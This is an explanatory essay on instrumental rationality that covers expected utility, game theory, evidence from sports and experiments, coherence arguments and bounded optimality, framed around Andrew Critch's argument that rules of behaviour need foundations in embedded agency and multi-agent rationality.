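# Embedded agency and multi-agent rationality as foundations for a theory of how to act

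## What instrumental rationality is and what its present tools assume

Instrumental rationality is choosing well among the means to whatever ends one has. Philosophers contrast it with epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs in ways that tend to produce true ones. Two formal theories address instrumental rationality. Decision theory covers a single agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) facing an uncertain world, and game theory covers agents whose outcomes depend on one another's choices. Both took roughly their present form in the 1940s and 1950s.

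An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates epistemic from instrumental rationality. A woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. If she mixes it with tonic and drinks it, she has chosen a sensible means to her end given her belief, and her mistake is the belief itself. If we change the example so that the bottle holds gin and she knows it, she makes a different mistake if she pours the gin down the sink while wanting the drink more than anything else that evening. Her choice is then at fault, even though her beliefs are correct. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) compares epistemic rationality to building accurate maps and instrumental rationality to steering the future where one wants it to go.

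The ends can be anything. Someone who wants to give money away can pursue that end well or badly, and so can a madman who wants to start a nuclear war. If the madman knows which button starts the war and presses it, he has made no instrumental mistake. Some philosophers take this as a reason to think practical reason must judge ends too. The standard tools take ends as given and don't address that dispute.

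### Tools for belief

Advice on how to form beliefs can draw on four well-developed disciplines. Logic determines which conclusions must be true if the premises are. Probability theory covers how degrees of confidence in uncertain claims must fit together. For example, someone who is 70% sure it will rain must be 30% sure it won't. Statistics covers how to draw conclusions about a population or process from a limited, noisy sample, and how large an error to expect. Causal inference distinguishes causation from mere correlation. For example, barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Andrew Critch's *Curating “The Epistemic Sequences” (list v.0.1)* (2022) contrasts these disciplines with the less tested fields behind advice on how to behave.

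One result from probability theory, Bayes' rule, comes up constantly in work on rational choice. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E. By definition this is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The same definition with the letters swapped gives P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting that into the first line yields Bayes' rule:

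P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. The local forecaster predicts rain on 70% of the days that turn out wet and on 20% of the days that stay dry. The forecaster then correctly predicts rain on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of all days and wrongly predicts it on 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, for a total of 35%. It rains on 21/35 = 60% of the days when the forecaster predicts rain. A resident who knows nothing else and hears the prediction should go from 30% confidence in rain to 60%.

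Bayesian reasoning about the world at large works the same way with many more hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a reasoner who starts with a large collection of hypotheses about the world and rules out those that observations contradict. The remaining hypotheses keep their relative weights, which are scaled up to add to one again.

### Expected utility

A 60% chance of rain does not by itself settle whether to carry an umbrella. That also depends on how much the walker minds getting wet and how much she minds the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the case out with these numbers:

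| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it: 5 | dry, carrying it: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and each cell holds an outcome with its utility, a number for how much the walker prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability given the act. In symbols, with Σ meaning "add up over all outcomes o":

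EU(act) = Σ P(o given the act) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should take it.

The better choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as well as their ranking. Suppose the utilities are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for having hands free. The ranking is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the better choice changes from taking it to leaving it. We therefore need to explain where the sizes of the gaps come from.

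One argument for caring about an average is that over a great many independent gambles of the same kind, the average gain is almost certain to come close to the expected value. The argument is good in a casino, but it has much less force for choosing a career or a spouse, which most people do only a few times and never twice under the same conditions.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a better answer to both questions in 1944, though Frank Ramsey had already suggested the basic idea in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it using a choice of holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You can find out by how much by imagining a lottery whose only prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery ticket exactly as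 much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This already presumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the presumption by starting from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
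- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when you mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

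Some of the conditions are harder to accept than others. The "money pump" argument supports transitivity. Someone who would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A ends up with A again and less money, and could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. It implies that you would accept some small risk of death for ten dollars, and people do take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

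Independence is the condition that people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais showed this with a pair of choices, which can be set out using a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. In the second, you can have $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on any other ticket either way. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option you pick, so under independence they should make no difference. Whether people who choose this way are irrational is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative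 Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it, along with infinite value, goods that resist comparison and imprecise probabilities.

The theorem fixes the utility numbers only up to scale and zero point. If U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. In the holiday case, one could give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok would then get 4, and the person's choices would not change.

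It follows that one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's. You and I might rank the three cities identically, and even be indifferent at the same 3/4 chance, although I love Cardiff and you merely dislike it less than the other two. Our choices between lotteries would not reveal this difference. So without some further assumption, it makes no sense to add my utility to yours or to ask which of us gains more from a deal.

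### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory applies when each player's outcome depends on both their own choices and those of the other players (Pacuit and Roy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). A best response is a move that gives a player at least as much expected utility as any other move, given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one for each player, in which every move is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own move.

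The most famous game in the field is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came up with it around 1950 at the Rand Corporation, a military research institute, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

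Staying silent is "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confessing is "defecting". One common way to put numbers on the outcomes is this, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do, or even know Column's payoffs. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. Column's position is identical, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

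Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's own expected payoff.

The payoffs are utilities, so they already include whatever the players care about. If the prisoners cared enough about each other to prefer silence, the numbers would be different and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma can also arise between two generous people who support different causes. With these numbers, mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of 2.5.

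Flood and Dresher doubted that the equilibrium was the natural solution of such a game. They had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into steady defection. Nash replied, reasonably, that playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one, because a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. His point does not affect the argument for defecting in a single round.

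### The assumptions behind the tools

Standard decision theory places the agent outside the world it is choosing about. In the umbrella table, the states are things beyond the walker's control, and no state rules out either act, so she can read along each row and see what would happen. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, needed the stronger assumption that the chosen act does not change how probable the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates the difficulty with a smoker deciding whether to quit. The obvious states are the different lengths of life the smoker might have, but quitting changes their probabilities. Savage's method therefore requires other states, such as the various ways the smoker's body might be disposed to react to smoke. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids this problem by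 letting the probabilities of states depend on the act. The drawback is that it treats the agent's own acts as facts with probabilities like any others, much as an outside observer would.

Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call an agent "dualistic" if it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. They give the example of a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because his brain isn't in the game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can choose well by finding the presses that lead to the best result. An agent that is part of its environment has no such function to work with.

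Game theory adds the assumption that Row can treat Column's move like the weather in the umbrella table, as a state that doesn't depend on what Row does. The argument for defecting compares 5 with 3 while holding Column's move at "cooperate", then 1 with 0 while holding it at "defect". The test for a Nash equilibrium likewise changes one player's move and keeps the others fixed. This seems fair for two strangers in separate cells, since neither can affect the other before both have answered. But if Column's move were certain to match Row's, whatever Row did, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 to Row could never occur, and Row would be choosing between 3 and 1.

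## The argument that rules of behaviour need a new foundation

In 2022 Andrew Critch, a researcher on individual and collective decision-making, argued for a new foundation in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. His subject was the Sequences, a long series of essays, mostly by Yudkowsky, that mixes advice on what to believe with advice on how to act. Critch trusted the advice on belief much more. His argument comes down to four claims:

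1. Advice on belief rests on logic, probability, statistics and causal inference, which people have tested heavily in many fields.
2. Advice on behaviour rests on decision theory, game theory, political theory, ethics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). People have tested these much less.
3. Philosophers have tried for millennia to work out how people should behave, but their failure doesn't show that the task is impossible.
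4. Two unfinished theories could fill the gap: embedded agency, about agents that are part of the world they act on, and multi-agent rationality, about agents that reason about one another.

Critch thought the breakthroughs might come within a decade. People would then need to use the results widely for roughly 30 years before anyone could write a guide to behaviour as trustworthy as the advice on belief.

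### How well tested the advice on belief is

In *Curating “The Epistemic Sequences” (list v.0.1)*, Critch removed the essays that were mainly about conduct from a selection. He kept one that seemed to encourage cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) because its explicit subject was the factual question of whether cryonics works. He removed one on valid argument and civilisation because its claims about how people coordinate rest on game theory. He also counted his own research among the untested work, including his algorithms for dividing goods fairly and his methods for combining experts' judgements.

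Critch described the claim about testing as broadly verifiable and referred readers to standard textbooks. The claim is easy to accept for probability and statistics, which insurers use to set premiums and regulators use to judge drug trials. But people can use good tools badly. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had put far too much trust in the psychology of the time, and psychologists had used statistics to produce it. People could also misapply a sound theory of behaviour and give bad advice.

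### "Tried and false"

Another reader objected that decision theory and game theory are older than causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows now common in causal inference, and so have a better claim to be "tried and true". The reader added that one can see Jeffrey's decision theory as an extension of probability theory.

Critch agreed about Jeffrey but considered it a huge limitation that Jeffrey's theory covers only one agent. He also pointed out that causal graphs are newer than the practices they organise. Judea Pearl developed the graphs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but researchers had been representing causes with systems of equations since the 1930s.

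Critch replied that game theory is "more 'tried and false' than 'tried and true'". In his view, people who study or practise geopolitics know that Nash equilibria are poor models of how powerful states interact, and psychologists know the same about individuals. He said correlated equilibria, in which each player acts on a signal such as a traffic light and no player gains by ignoring it, are poor models too. Robert Aumann, John Harsanyi, Richard Stearns and others had warned in a 1967 report to government on arms reduction that mathematical models of games fitted real applications poorly. Critch attributed the mismatch partly to the fact that people and states can see something of how others make decisions.

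A third reader thought these examples missed the point because a theory of rationality covers how people should interact. It can be right even if people don't follow it, just as arithmetic is right even when people add incorrectly. This is a fair defence of decision theory for a single agent, but a weaker one of game theory, because a Nash equilibrium move may be a bad one if the other players don't play the equilibrium.

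The same reader thought both theories also fail as advice, because they seem to imply that people shouldn't vote. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to the voter. Her vote is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, less than the bus fare. But this calculation assumes she cares only about herself. If she cares equally about 100 million fellow citizens who would each gain $1,000, her vote is worth $10,000. The reader's other worry is harder to answer. Many people feel they should ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home, and neither theory takes that question into account.

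### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

The evidence for game theory is best in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A penalty kick in football is a good example, because the goalkeeper usually has to pick a side before seeing where the ball is going. Suppose the kicker's chances of scoring are as follows (the numbers are invented, and left and right are as the kicker sees them):

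| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 60% | 90% |
| Kick right | 90% | 70% |

A kicker who always shoots right will soon face keepers who always dive right, and will score 70% of the time. Suppose instead that he shoots left on a random 40% of his kicks. If the keeper dives left, he scores with probability 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%. If the keeper dives right, he scores with probability 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%. He therefore scores 78% of the time whichever way the keeper dives, and no other mixture guarantees him as much. The keeper can hold him to 78% by diving left on a random 40% of kicks. This pair of mixtures is the game's Nash equilibrium, and economists call such play "minimax".

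The kicker's guarantee holds even against a foolish keeper. A player in a zero-sum game can therefore use minimax without assuming that the opponent is rational.

If a kicker plays minimax, he should score equally often on both sides, since otherwise he should shoot more often at the better one. His choices should also follow no pattern that a keeper could learn. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found both in professional football. His data covered 1,417 kicks, with 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. He could reject equal scoring rates at the 5% significance level for only two of the kickers, and chance alone would produce about one such rejection. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, criticise the analysis for ignoring differences between the goalkeepers a kicker faced. Karl Tuyls and colleagues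 later confirmed Palacios-Huerta's result on 12,399 kicks, as *Stop Guessing* (2025) recounts, though they also found that the best advice depends on a player's style.

LSE's *Improving the odds of winning in professional football* lists Chelsea and Barcelona among the clubs that received recommendations based on the research, and the Dutch and English national teams consulted it during the 2010 World Cup. The Dutch goalkeeping coach praised the detail of the reports, but his praise is weak evidence that they helped the team win any matches.

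Tennis gives researchers much more data, because the same two players meet in the same situation many times in an afternoon. Gauriot and colleagues examined nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 professional matches. They found no significant difference in how often men won when serving to the left or the right. Women's win rates were less equal. The test has a random element, so the researchers ran it many times. About 45% of the runs on women's first serves rejected equal win rates at the 5% level, against none for men. Women's results fit equal win rates well when the receiver ranked in the top half and poorly when she didn't. The same test rejected equilibrium in every run on 5,250 choices from a well-known 1987 laboratory experiment. Experience evidently helps, although even the professionals were somewhat predictable from one serve to the next.

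Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached a different conclusion with a more detailed model. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction, and they let the chance of success depend on the score and on where the server's last two first serves had gone. Most of the elite men they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, won more often in some directions than in others. They estimated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better. The gain can be this large because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. They don't recommend the strategy, because the estimate assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, but they also found less predictable strategies that still improved on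 what the players did.

Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found larger departures in American sports, using data on more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too seldom. They estimated that a baseball team could win as many as two more games a season by correcting its pitching mistake.

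These failures count against game theory as a description of how professionals play, but it works fairly well as advice, since in each case it helped researchers find a way for the players to win more. The third reader's defence therefore works for zero-sum games.

### Auctions and matching markets

Game theorists have also had success in designing markets. An example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to you. If the highest rival bid is $80, a bid of $100 wins the painting for $80, and bidding higher gains you nothing. If the highest rival bid is $120, a bid of $100 loses, but you could win only by paying $20 more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding exactly what the painting is worth to you is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever your rivals do.

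Matching markets, which assign people to places without using prices, can have a similar property. In a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each medical graduate applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A hospital can drop someone it has kept if a better applicant applies later. A late application therefore has the same chance as an early one, so a graduate loses nothing by trying her favourite first. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson used a version of this procedure to redesign the American market for junior hospital doctors in the 1990s.

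In both cases the designers chose the rules so that nobody has to predict anyone else. This is useful when someone has the power to write the rules, but less useful to a person who has to take the situation as it is, such as someone deciding whether to trust a business partner.

### The centipede game and the guessing game

In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles. Suppose the piles start at 40 cents and 10 cents and there are four turns:

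| What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4 the second player does better to take $3.20 than to pass and get $1.60. The first player can foresee this and should take $1.60 on turn 3 rather than get 80 cents. The same reasoning applies on turns 2 and 1, so in equilibrium the first player takes 40 cents immediately. Students in experiments usually pass at least once. According to Gauriot and colleagues, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess experts, who ought to be good at reasoning backwards from the end of a game, play much like students.

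Taking at once is poor advice against such people. If the first player passes, she gets 20 cents if her opponent takes immediately and can get $1.60 if he doesn't. On average, passing is worth more than the 40 cents she would get by taking at once, as long as the chance that he takes immediately is below 6/7.

In the guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so it makes no sense to name anything above 67. If everyone realises this, the limit drops to 45, and so on down to 0, which is the equilibrium. But hardly anyone names 0 when they first play. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. If most people think that way, the winning number is about 22, and a player who names 0 loses to anyone who names 22.

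These two games could be unusual, since theorists designed them to be awkward. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested the theory on a much broader set. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two moves per player and collected 93,460 choices from people recruited online. Each person played 20 games, each once and with a new partner, and saw no results until the end. The stakes were low. Participants received $2 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents that depended on one game drawn at random, according to the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024).

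Completeness measures how accurately each theory predicts the players' choices, on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on those choices. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, and a model with three ordinary human limitations scored 82%. In this model, a player treats the other player's choice as random, dislikes risk, and chooses the better option often but not always.

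This invented game, with the row player's payoff first, illustrates the difference:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 18, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Row plays B | 34, 12 | 16, 2 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. A Row player who notices this should choose B and get 34, and in equilibrium every Row player does so. A Row player who treats Column's move as a coin toss expects (18 + 30)/2 = 24 from A and (34 + 16)/2 = 25 from B, which is almost a tie. The model turns the gap into a probability:

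P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (EU(B) − EU(A))))

η measures how reliably the player picks the better option, and at 0 she chooses at random. If η is 0.1 and we leave out the dislike of risk, 52% of Row players choose B. When Zhu and colleagues let the limitations vary from game to game, the score rose to 97%. People made more mistakes in games that were harder to work out.

The conditions were unfavourable to equilibrium theory, since the players had no practice and little money at stake. The study is still strong evidence that equilibrium poorly predicts how strangers behave in an unfamiliar situation, which is where a person would most want advice. "Tried and false" seems right to me for games like these but too harsh for zero-sum games and designed markets. None of these experiments tests Critch's claim about states.

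### Whether the task is possible

Critch argued that philosophers' long search for universally useful rules of behaviour doesn't show that such rules can't exist, though many people think it does. One could once have drawn the same conclusion about methods for finding the truth, which philosophers worked on for millennia before the 20th century brought rapid progress in logic, probability, statistics and causal inference.

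The comparison shows that a long failure can end, but it is weak evidence that this one will end soon. Bayes' rule dates from the 18th century, so the tools for belief developed over a long period rather than in one burst of progress. They were also easier to test, because a forecast of rain is right or wrong for everyone in town, while people with different goals can disagree about whether a choice turned out well.

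A formal theory also may not be the only route to a guide to behaviour. One reader was trying to connect traditional wisdom about the virtues with modern social science, and suggested that work as a starting point. Builders put up sound bridges before Newton, and such a guide could likewise be useful before anyone had a theory to derive it from.

### A century of research

Another reader thought Critch's timetable was far too optimistic. This reader had found the existing work on multi-agent rationality either extremely narrow or poorly founded, and estimated that a universal theory was more than a hundred years away, "barring superhuman advances in math".

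Such advances have since arrived. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, while the number needed for the determinant does not. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

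Forecasts have not kept up with this. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner whether AI would need several more years to prove that hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. He woke the next morning to news of the proof. The reader's estimate of a hundred years now looks poor for any part of the work that consists of proving theorems.

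However, much of the work is finding the right definitions, which comes before proving theorems. Valiant had stated his conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, exactly, so the AI systems had a definite target. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that, besides the engineering, people still had to work out what it means to build an agent that learns and pursues goals inside the physical world. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from a definition of good choice, but not whether the definition is right. AI may help people find better definitions, but the proof of VP ≠ VNP is little evidence that it will.

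Testing in use is harder to speed up. Critch allowed for an "AI-augmented equivalent" of his 30 years, and AI can shorten some of it. Researchers can run millions of games between programs overnight, and Zhu and colleagues needed only ten minutes of each participant's time. But a rule for choosing a career or keeping a treaty takes years to show its results. Economists still disagree about even the narrow question of whether tennis players serve in equilibrium, which they have studied since 2001.

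Advice about dealing with other people also has to keep working once others know about it or follow it. A server who adopts the best strategy against today's receivers will lose the advantage once they learn it, and a rule of trust that works for a few people might fail if everyone followed it and cheats noticed. Testing such advice requires either a population that has adopted it or a simulation that predicts people accurately. Zhu and colleagues used more than 90,000 human choices to predict play well in games with two players and two moves each.

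## What a foundation for rules of behaviour would have to provide

Some theorems of probability lead to rules that people can follow without calculating anything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before you see a piece of evidence, the confidence you expect to have afterwards, on average, must equal the confidence you have now.

The proof takes two lines. A hypothesis H can be true together with the evidence E or true without it, so

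P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In the earlier example of the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster predicts rain on 35% of days, and it rains on 21/35, or 60%, of those. He predicts dry weather on the other 65%, and it rains on 9/65, or about 14%, of those. When a resident hears the forecast, her confidence in rain will go from 30% to either 60% or about 14%. The average, weighted by how often he makes each forecast, is 0.35 × 21/35 + 0.65 × 9/65 = 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, which is where she started.

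The practical rule is to ask, before looking at the evidence, what you would conclude from the opposite result. If both results would make you more confident in the same belief, you have made a mistake. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described this mistake in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous.

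The theorem also shows how much a surprise should matter. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that a flat battery is why her car won't start. A jump start works 99% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong. Her confidence should rise to 98% if it works and drop to 10% if it fails. She will probably become a little more confident, and this balances the small chance that she becomes much less so.

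A theory of action would need to produce rules as usable as this one. That sets five requirements:

- Its advice must make sense for an agent inside the world. If a walker is already certain that she will take her umbrella, the probability that she leaves it at home is 0. The definition of P(she gets wet | she leaves it) then divides by 0, although she needs that number to choose.
- People must be able to use it with limited time and computing power. Asking about the opposite result takes a few seconds.
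- It must remain good advice when other people follow it too. The weather doesn't change when the whole town listens to the forecast, but a quiet back road stops being quiet when a thousand drivers hear about it.
- It must be specific enough to choose between options. A rule that permits both taking a job and refusing it is no help to someone with an offer.
- People must have used it widely enough to know that it works.

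Yudkowsky's rule is weakest on specificity. It can expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't determine how confident the driver should have been about her battery.

### Coherence arguments

One way to support a rule of choice is to show that people who break it can end up worse off than they needed to be. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a professor who joins a university in 1955. There are three possible contracts:

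| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. He starts with A. The dean lets him swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The professor ends with the contract he started with and has lost $60.

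If he knew all three offers in advance, he could avoid this by stopping at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean announces three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

The professor reasons backwards. If he reached the last offer, he would accept it, since he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, so he would accept B, which he prefers. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with B, and he prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

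The argument assumes that the professor chooses at each step only by comparing what he can still get. If he could resolve to refuse everything and keep to that resolution, he would save his $20. Gustafsson considers this response and rejects it.

Gustafsson offers similar arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and a slightly weaker one for continuity. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to the argument for completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But the two are so hard to compare that it might not, in which case her preferences are incomplete. She could then swap the egg for the album and the album for the egg minus a dollar, leaving her a dollar worse off, but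 she doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that she never take anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. This policy protects her from every such trap and never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so the objection affects them too.

Thornley's policy seems a good answer. Even a successful money pump would show only that the professor should change his preferences, without showing how. He could escape by deciding that he prefers A to C, or that he prefers C to B.

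### Performance guarantees

Other theorems show that a method will do nearly as well as the best of some set of alternatives. Suppose an investor follows one of ten advisers each day and afterwards sees how all ten did. Each day's loss is a number from 0 to 1. Her regret is her total loss minus the lowest total loss of any adviser.

A standard method keeps this small. The investor gives all ten advisers equal weight at first, and lowers an adviser's weight after each loss by a fixed percentage for each unit lost. Each day she picks an adviser at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. If she sets the percentage well, her expected regret after T days with N advisers is at most

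√(T × ln N / 2)

For ten advisers, the bound is 34 after 1,000 days and 107 after 10,000. The bound per day drops from 0.034 to 0.011 and keeps shrinking towards zero. The method takes little computation, and the investor doesn't need to assume anything about how markets work. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, has a similar long-run guarantee.

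These guarantees depend on having many attempts. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) points out that someone who falls into a trap may get no second try. An investor who loses everything in the first week can't use the next 1,000 days.

Regret can also mislead when other people react to what you do, because the usual definition holds their moves fixed, as the test for a Nash equilibrium does. Suppose you play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner who cooperates in the first round and then copies your previous move. If you always defect, you get 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Your regret is zero, because defecting was the better reply to each move your partner actually made. But if you had always cooperated, your partner would have too, and your total would have been 300.

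### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard of rationality that takes limited computing power into account from the start. Except in trivial settings, no agent can maximise expected utility at every instant, because calculation takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose.

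Russell and Subramanian ask which program does best on a given machine in a given environment. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given set of grandmasters under tournament rules. Any such program is "bounded-optimal". A real machine can always meet this standard, even if nobody knows which program does so.

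For example, suppose a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The quick one takes 2 seconds and its action scores 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The machine must act at a deadline equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. It then takes the best action it has found, and scores 0 if no procedure has finished.

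| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers but meets the deadline only 30% of the time. Running it after the other two adds nothing, since it would finish after 14 seconds. If the machine knew the deadline would come at 8 seconds, it should run the slow procedure alone.

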